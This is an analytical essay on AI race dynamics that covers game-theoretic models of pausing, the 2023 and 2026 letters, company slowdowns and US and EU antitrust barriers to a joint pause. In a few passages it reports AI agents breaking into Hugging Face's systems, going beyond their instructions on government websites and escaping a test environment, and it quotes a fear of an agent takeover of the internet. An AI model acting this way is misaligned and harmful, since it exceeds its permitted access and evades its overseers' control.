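Competition alone may explain some of AI companies' risky choices, while others may also depend on beliefs about lasting advantage. OpenAI reportedly moved up the release of GPT-5.2 within weeks of Google releasing Gemini 3. Fear of losing ChatGPT's users is enough to explain that, even if OpenAI's leaders thought the company could recover from a later launch. A company's refusal to pause for a year, even in the face of serious danger, is much easier to explain if its leaders believe it would never catch up.

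## Can one developer slow down alone, and what do conditional promises add?

AI developers often say that slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic used this argument when it limited its promise to pause. The argument assumes that rivals would continue at full speed, that they are less careful, and that a company loses its influence on safety when it loses the lead.

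Every developer can claim that its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right. Anthropic's chief executive also partly concedes that a developer can influence its rivals without leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then take more interest in those practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as a reason for Anthropic not to race for the lead, since racing pushes others to race too.

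It is harder to judge whether rivals would continue at full speed, because that depends on what they gain by racing and what they expect others to do.

### When a conditional promise helps

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In the tables below, which use invented numbers, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The payoffs here form a prisoner's dilemma:

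| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is best for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Conditional commitments, which are promises to slow down only if the rival does, don't help by themselves. If B slows down, A gets 4 by breaking its promise and only 3 by keeping it. B can foresee this, so it races.

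In a trust dilemma, winning alone is worth less than slowing down together:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to slow down if B does, but to race if B races. Without a promise, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so, and mistrust alone could keep both racing. A conditional promise, to slow down if B does, protects A from slowing down alone, and A has no reason to break it later. But A needs some way to check whether B has slowed down.

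An enforceable contract or law can make the promise work in a prisoner's dilemma too, but only by changing the payoffs. If the penalty for breaking the promise were 2, A would get 2 by cheating and 3 by keeping its word, and the game would become a trust dilemma.

### When a leader may pause alone

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models how the size of the danger determines what firms will do. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (pausing) to full speed (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant rate, a fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safe level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits.

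A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a lower rate β when its rival's does. Firms that pace the frontier advance as fast as the threshold, while firms that race pull away from the threshold at speed 1 − g.

The result is easiest to follow if the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, is the same everywhere above the threshold.

| Hazard | What can last | Reason |
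|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but neither will pace if the other always races |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | A leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress, so each firm's net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but each will race if it expects the other to.

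The middle range is therefore a trust dilemma, in which conditional commitments can help. They can't help at lower hazards, because the firms prefer racing together and would reject even an enforceable agreement. The public might still want such an agreement, since the firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profits. If the firms also counted the harm to others, they would pace more readily.

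The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so the leader may pause alone to reduce it, and the follower adds no danger by catching up. Whether the leader benefits from pausing depends on what the follower does next. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts exactly at the threshold with a small lead. If the follower will pace once it draws level, slowing down is worthwhile because the leader gets lasting safety in return for its lead. If the follower will race whatever happens, the leader races immediately, because doing so earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower catches up.

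The argument that slowing down hands the lead to a less careful rival is correct only in the second case. But the leader has to decide before the follower catches up, when it cannot yet tell the two cases apart, so a credible promise from the follower would be valuable. A leader that is already far above the threshold keeps racing, however, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long.

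Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, six months after building it, and safe progress is half as fast as full speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains the equivalent of three months at full speed before anyone can respond. In the middle range of hazard, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough, because a longer one makes cheating worthwhile, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Outside evaluators with access to developers' internal work could shorten the delay. It may be long in practice, given reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models in November 2026 than the ones they sold.

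In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the extra growth that firms gain by racing. Gan's developers, by contrast, respond to better safety research by speeding up. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may still race if each expects the other to, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Their model also assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is, and in reality nobody does.

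### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan calculates what happens if one of three developers cuts its capability research and the other two respond in their own best interest. All three again start with a 50% research share, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%. The last column below comes from applying Gan's formula for the contest to these cases. Each developer starts with a one-in-three chance of winning the prize.

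| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe, one developer restrained | Catastrophe, same limit for all | Restrained developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In this model, one developer's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three developers. The rivals slow down a little too, but if the prize is small compared with what developers keep without winning it, slight restraint by one makes the others speed up.

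At 0.06%, the restrained developer almost gives up the contest, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%. The calculation assumes that all three developers are equally careful, so it leaves out any harm from handing the lead to a reckless rival.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Developers in this model choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't sustain pacing by watching one another and threatening to resume racing, as they can in some of Fudenberg and Koh's cases. The models therefore differ less on whether developers want to cheat than on whether rivals would notice and respond in time.

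Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices, which bind firms to a choice in advance, among the policies that can make people better off in some circumstances. In their model, firms race at an expected loss when many compete. Such firms could all gain from a binding limit that none of them would adopt alone.

### The letters of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

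No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated xAI. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail, but added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a reason unrelated to competition for rejecting the 2023 pause proposal. He thinks researchers would have learned little from studying that year's models, which could barely act by themselves or deceive anyone. If he is right, the letter's failure is weak evidence that competition prevents pauses. But he gave this explanation three years later, and his company, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI, had other reasons not to stop.

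On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a more modest letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, which was easy for them to do because it committed them to nothing.

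### September 2026

OpenAI had already halted some training that July, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Heath reported in August that the company had also shifted resources towards safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

On September 12, Amodei proposed pacing in three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to one of them, admitting outside evaluators. The other two steps required other parties to act. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

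Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal fanatically. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the details still needed work. None of them named a speed, a date or a way to check compliance, so they were expressing agreement, not making conditional commitments. Altman did say that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The delay had a cost, but it didn't limit the company's research.

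David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, replied the same night that the companies should slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity but a weak way to judge whether a slowdown is a good idea. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

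Trump had just agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His refusal to slow the industry down removed the most obvious way to enforce a common limit.

On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had also escaped from a secure test environment the weekend before, despite the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more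 persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

OpenAI did not make its pause conditional on what its rivals did. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. But OpenAI itself decided when that condition was met. The July halt evidently lasted less than three months, because training must have resumed by late September for OpenAI to pause it again. The company had also just suffered embarrassing security failures, which explain its decision better than Amodei's essay does.

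### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

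By a rough estimate from Gan's formula, a developer six weeks behind two equally matched rivals would have a 31% chance of winning the race instead of 33%, if the whole delay lasted to the end. The formula uses an assumed sensitivity to arrival dates, and the delay would lower the developer's chance further in a much more decisive race. Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, according to a comment on StanislavKrym's post.

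Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, after falling below their initial price the week before. Many things move a share price, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't consider it a disaster.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research is also unconditional. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The difference may reflect how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, though a company might also start an experiment with a short period for practical reasons. The wait doesn't stop research, since staff can keep using older models.

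Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

| Step | Commitment | Condition | Who can check it | Cost to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | None by leading developers | All key developers pause | Nobody | None |
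| July 2026 staff letter | None | | Nobody | Hardly any |
| Amodei's essay and its supporters | Limits on progress, without figures | Agreement among rivals and help from governments | Nobody yet, but Anthropic promised to admit evaluators | Hardly any |
| OpenAI's September pause | No training of its most advanced models | Lasts until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | OpenAI | Weeks or more of training |
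| Anthropic's delay | No pretraining of its next model until at least January | None | Anthropic, and probably the evaluators inside it | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | None | Anthropic, and probably the evaluators inside it | Slightly slower research |

The developers have therefore slowed down alone only briefly, and have reserved larger slowdowns for a joint agreement that doesn't exist. None of them has publicly promised to slow down by a specific amount if named rivals do the same, so these events don't show whether such a promise would work.

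Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down within three months, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in September and the rivalry between them remained intense. This counts against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. The main change was in the companies' view of the danger. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a higher hazard can make pacing worthwhile even if the gains from racing stay the same.

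### Slowing down by no more than the lead over China

Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger national security. He writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. By his figures, a slowdown within democracies could therefore gain a year at best, which is the low end of the "extra year or two" he hopes for.

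In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that even two years would be far too little. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. This strategy is conditional, but it starts with developers giving up some of their lead. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. The proposal also depends on China seeing a pause as a sign of good faith rather than a chance to catch up, and Soviet leaders did not see good faith in President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

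The limit applies to American developers as a group. If Anthropic alone stopped for a year, OpenAI and Google could preserve the American lead. The risk to a developer's own position is therefore a reason only against pausing alone, and the risk to the country's lead is a reason only against pausing together.

Amodei's limit is also based on a lead of a fixed number of months, but a pause would use up less of that lead if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. If so, the United States could slow down now and still move faster later.

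Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work.

The danger of losing the lead is also uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei doesn't fully support his claims. A small lead in AI models doesn't obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amodei's limit is most convincing if the technology gives its first owner a decisive advantage, and much less convincing if a Chinese lead of a few months would be as temporary as the American one.

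### Do slowdowns serve the leaders?

Critics say a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown could let the leading developers keep their lead. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was sincere but that his proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

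A common speed limit could keep AI companies in their current ranking, because companies that advance at the same speed stay the same distance apart. New rules could also restrict the cheaper Chinese open models that some American businesses use, which would leave Anthropic and OpenAI with less competition.

The criticism applies much less to unilateral delays. A leader that pauses alone loses part of its lead, as Anthropic did if its rivals kept training in November and December. Musk's support is also hard for the critics to explain, because his company was trying to catch up and a freeze would have left it behind, although he gave up nothing by offering that support.

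The details of a limit matter more than who proposes it. A waiting period for any model that advances the industry's frontier would hold back the leading company and let the others catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to support it.

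## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from agreeing to slow down?

Developers that agree to slow down are agreeing to give customers less than competition would, and American antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements. In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a waiver so that rivals could talk about safety. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), claiming that the companies had already made an illegal deal.

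### What the Sherman Act prohibits

In 1882 a lawyer for the Standard Oil Company created a trust that let 14 oil refiners jointly set their output and prices, according to a speech on antitrust and AI by Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Sugar, lead and other industries copied the idea, and Congress responded in 1890 with the Sherman Act. Section 1 bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes, and customers can sue for treble damages (three times their losses).

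Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own doesn't violate it, even if it hopes others will follow. An agreement needn't be written, because a court can infer one from how companies behave, but similar behavior alone isn't enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that regional phone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because each company had its own reasons to stay out.

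Courts judge most agreements between competitors by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the companies can reply that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", or in themselves. Rivals that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output normally lose without a chance to justify the agreement.

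A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because developers would promise one another not to build or release products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers it the kind of safety cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn output limits per se, meaning without weighing their effects. The Court did weigh the effects of limits on televised college football, because teams must agree on some things to have a league at all, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers could hope for the same treatment but would find it harder to get, since none of them needs its rivals' consent to sell a chatbot.

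In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the four largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. The carmakers' slowdown harmed the public, while AI developers say that theirs would protect it, but both involve competitors agreeing to hold back a technology.

Shared safety research carries less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down because it produces something useful, such as a better test, and leaves each company free to develop and sell what it likes. An agreed minimum testing period before each launch would fall between the two. Developers could present it as a technical standard, which courts usually judge by its effects, but it would also delay products.

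### Safety as a defense

The main precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do worse work and so endanger the public. People now make much the same argument about AI developers.

The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the engineers were right about the danger. Companies may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition is harmful. Congress had decided that competition produces better goods and services, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. Congress's assumption isn't always true, since competition made vehicle inspections in Chile worse. But under this decision, it is up to Congress to make exceptions.

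Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't parties to any sale. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a pause that depends on monitoring and test results. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

### Coordinated pausing

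Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most developed proposal for a joint pause. As Felstead describes it, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit.

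| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, possibly illegal per se |

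Measures such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would both make a pause hold and help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty to keep them from cheating, but courts generally won't enforce a penalty in an illegal contract.

Conditional commitments raise a similar problem, because a developer's public promise to slow down if its rivals do the same looks like an offer. Anthropic came close to this in a June 2026 essay on AI that designs its own successors. It wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", but it didn't name any rivals or say how much it would slow down.

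An older example is OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. If the two negotiated terms, a court might treat the deal as an agreement to restrict output.

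A company's lawyers might advise against a pause even if it could survive in court. Felstead expects them to worry about years of litigation, treble damages and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

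Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint is based on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

| Part of the case | What the plaintiffs cite | What the companies could reply |
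|---|---|---|
| Offer | Amodei's essay of September 12 | He was also addressing governments, and he proposed no specific speed |
| Acceptance | Public support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis the same day | They agreed with an opinion and did not promise to do anything about their speed |
| Confirmation | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Rivals may lawfully work together on safety, and he did not mention SpaceXAI |
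| Awareness of risk | Amodei asked for a waiver, and Altman said OpenAI need not wait for one | A careful company asks before it acts |

Altman's remark is more ambiguous than the plaintiffs suggest. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He had just welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, so he may have meant assuring the public that models are safe, which companies can do without slowing down.

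The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI companies' employees, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The letter is good evidence that employees thought rivalry discouraged slowing down. In an antitrust case, it can also be evidence of a motive to collude.

The plaintiffs say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. To win damages, they would have to show that the products improved more slowly because of the alleged deal, and how much the missing improvements were worth. That would be hard to show just six days after the deal allegedly took place, though they could ask for an injunction against future harm.

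The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

No ruling had been reported by early December. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*, and their weakest point is likely Lehane's confirmation of weeks of joint work. The later delays at OpenAI and Anthropic could help either side. Each company gave its own reasons for stopping, but the plaintiffs could call the delays proof that the deal was working.

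### The request for a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not cover a pause that resulted from those conversations. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, so the companies may have wanted more than Amodei's wording suggests.

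A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC is only a promise not to sue, and it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. A president's approval doesn't make an agreement legal either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies did not gain immunity for their scheme because officials knew about it and went along with it. The same would apply to any limits that developers agreed on at the meetings they promised in the White House Accord.

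The administration opposes an exemption and accuses the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to protect their businesses from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, however, since a company could want an exemption to cover the period before regulations exist. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the AI companies, said there was "no world" in which he would let them have an exemption.

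Other senators were more willing to exempt AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. Congress must pass some version of that bill every year, so it was a promising place for the exemption. But negotiations on the bill continued, and Congress had enacted no exemption by the time the customers sued.

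Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and argue that developers can structure lawful safety talks without waiting for better leadership in Washington. Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, makes no such accusation in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, but he also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether developers need an exemption, and one of the answers it offered them was that they do not need one under existing law.

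These views conflict with Felstead's less than they seem to. He also opposes a general exemption and thinks many kinds of safety cooperation would survive a lawsuit. Developers can already discuss test methods without seeking permission, but they can't agree to hold off training larger models until a set date without legal risk, and a coordinated pause requires such an agreement.

### Lawful routes to a slowdown

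| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Any delay or pause | Rivals may carry on |
| Joint research | Shared tests, methods and reports of incidents | The law that protects joint research excludes limits on output |
| Asking the government for rules | Joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition | Companies can't privately agree to follow the rules before they exist |
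| Justice Department review letter | An answer in advance about a specific plan | It doesn't bind courts, customers or states |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Joint action under government supervision, with a defense against antitrust suits | The administration has to want it |
| Statute | A mandatory limit or an exemption | Congress has to pass it |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has courts judge qualifying joint research by its effects. If the companies have notified the government, it also limits damages to what plaintiffs actually lost. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the act to allow temporary limits on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and are subject to review. Another possible model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law.

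OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may have been the reason. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated the example in comments to the government, but it cited Felstead, so the explanation is still one person's guess. The companies also had a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from each other.

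Better guidance would help with cases like this. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new ones. So clearer rules for joint research are still possible, despite Ferguson's doubts about an exemption. New guidelines could also explain when officials would weigh the effects of a pause instead of treating it as illegal per se, though courts would not have to follow them.

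The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, comes closest to what Amodei asked for. If the president finds a threat to national defense, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. In 2020 the government let medical suppliers coordinate under the law to increase supply during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to slow an industry down would be new and open to dispute. An administration that sees speed as the way to beat China is also unlikely to find that speed threatens national defense.

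A law requiring developers to stop at certain capability levels would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Amodei proposed principles for such legislation in his November essay. All four companies could lobby for it together, as long as they did not start following a shared limit on development speed before it passed.

### European law

A US antitrust waiver would not protect developers in Europe. EU law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

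European law lets companies defend an agreement if it brings progress that benefits consumers and restricts competition no more than necessary. But *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards. Developers would have to judge for themselves whether a pause was legal and risk a fine if they were wrong, though the Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions.

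### Law or willingness?

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement with a fixed speed limit, verification and penalties. It hardly restricts anything else that developers have proposed. Each developer could have paused for longer than it did, given evaluators access earlier or asked Congress for a binding limit. The reason Amodei gave for rejecting the 2023 pause was unrelated to antitrust law.

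An exemption would also leave developers with the hardest problems, which are agreeing on a speed, trusting one another's reports and deciding what to do about China. Antitrust law only partly explains why none of them has named a specific speed, since a company could propose one to the government without promising anything to a rival.

The effect of antitrust law is hard to separate completely from developers' willingness to slow down. A developer may be willing only if it can check that its rivals have slowed down too, and the law makes a joint system of checks risky. The government's willingness matters as much as the companies', because every route that could protect a joint pause from lawsuits depends on the administration or Congress. David Sacks told the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, while the administration opposed the exemption that would let them do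 so together.

Developers could find out how far antitrust law restricts a joint pause by submitting a specific plan to the Justice Department, with a trigger for the pause, a maximum length and an outside auditor. A favorable letter would remove the threat of federal prosecution for as long as the department kept to it, though customers could still sue. A refusal would show that the companies were more willing to slow down together than the government was to allow it.

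## Which ways of easing competition would act on which choices?

Antitrust law can block private agreements between developers to slow down, as well as mergers that would greatly reduce competition. Governments have more options. They could reduce the number of developers, reduce the reward for winning, spread research findings, limit computing power, run their own project, pass laws that bind every developer, or reach an agreement with China. These measures change different parts of a developer's incentives, so they should affect different choices.

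In Gan's race model, developers go too fast because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the hazard it creates for others. Gan calculates what happens when one or both of these causes weaken:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
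| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, arriving first counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that may delay AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels.

### Fewer developers

With two developers instead of three, each has only one rival to take the prize from, and each counts half of the hazard it creates instead of a third. The hurdle for accepting a month of delay falls from 8.3% to 5%. (The prize makes up a larger part of everything at stake when fewer companies share the rest. If it were still half, the hurdle would fall to 4.25%.) By the same formula, a single developer would go no faster than the common rule.

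In Polborn's (2025) model, a single developer is also safest, but two developers are more dangerous than five. Reducing the field from five to two could therefore slow capability research, as in Gan's model, while loosening the restrictions on what AI systems may do, which is the choice Polborn models. Evidence from Chile's vehicle inspections also suggests that most of the benefit would come only with the last merger, from two companies to one.

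A monopoly would have serious drawbacks. The company could charge more and would have less reason to make its products reliable, since dissatisfied customers could not switch to a competitor. Death rates fell more at English hospitals that had more potential rivals. If very capable AI brings great economic and military power, the people running the only developer would hold much of that power. Their government would also depend on them for information about the technology, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

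A monopolist AI developer would still want autonomous agents. An agent that works unattended for days saves wages whether or not a rival sells one, and without a rival the monopolist could keep more of the savings. The developer would have less reason to hurry AI-led research, but that research would still be cheaper than paying people to do it.

### A smaller or shared prize

Gan's model multiplies the size of the prize by the importance of arriving early, so halving either changes the hurdle by the same amount and lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 49%. If arriving early mattered half as much, a one-year head start would multiply a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

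Making it easier for customers to switch to a later model would make arriving first less important, but it would also let a rival take customers more quickly. A company might then be more willing to pause for six months, because it could win its customers back, but might still rush a release by two weeks to avoid losing them.

Developers could also share the winnings through a windfall clause, a promise to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the model, the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect on safety as reducing the enmity between the teams.

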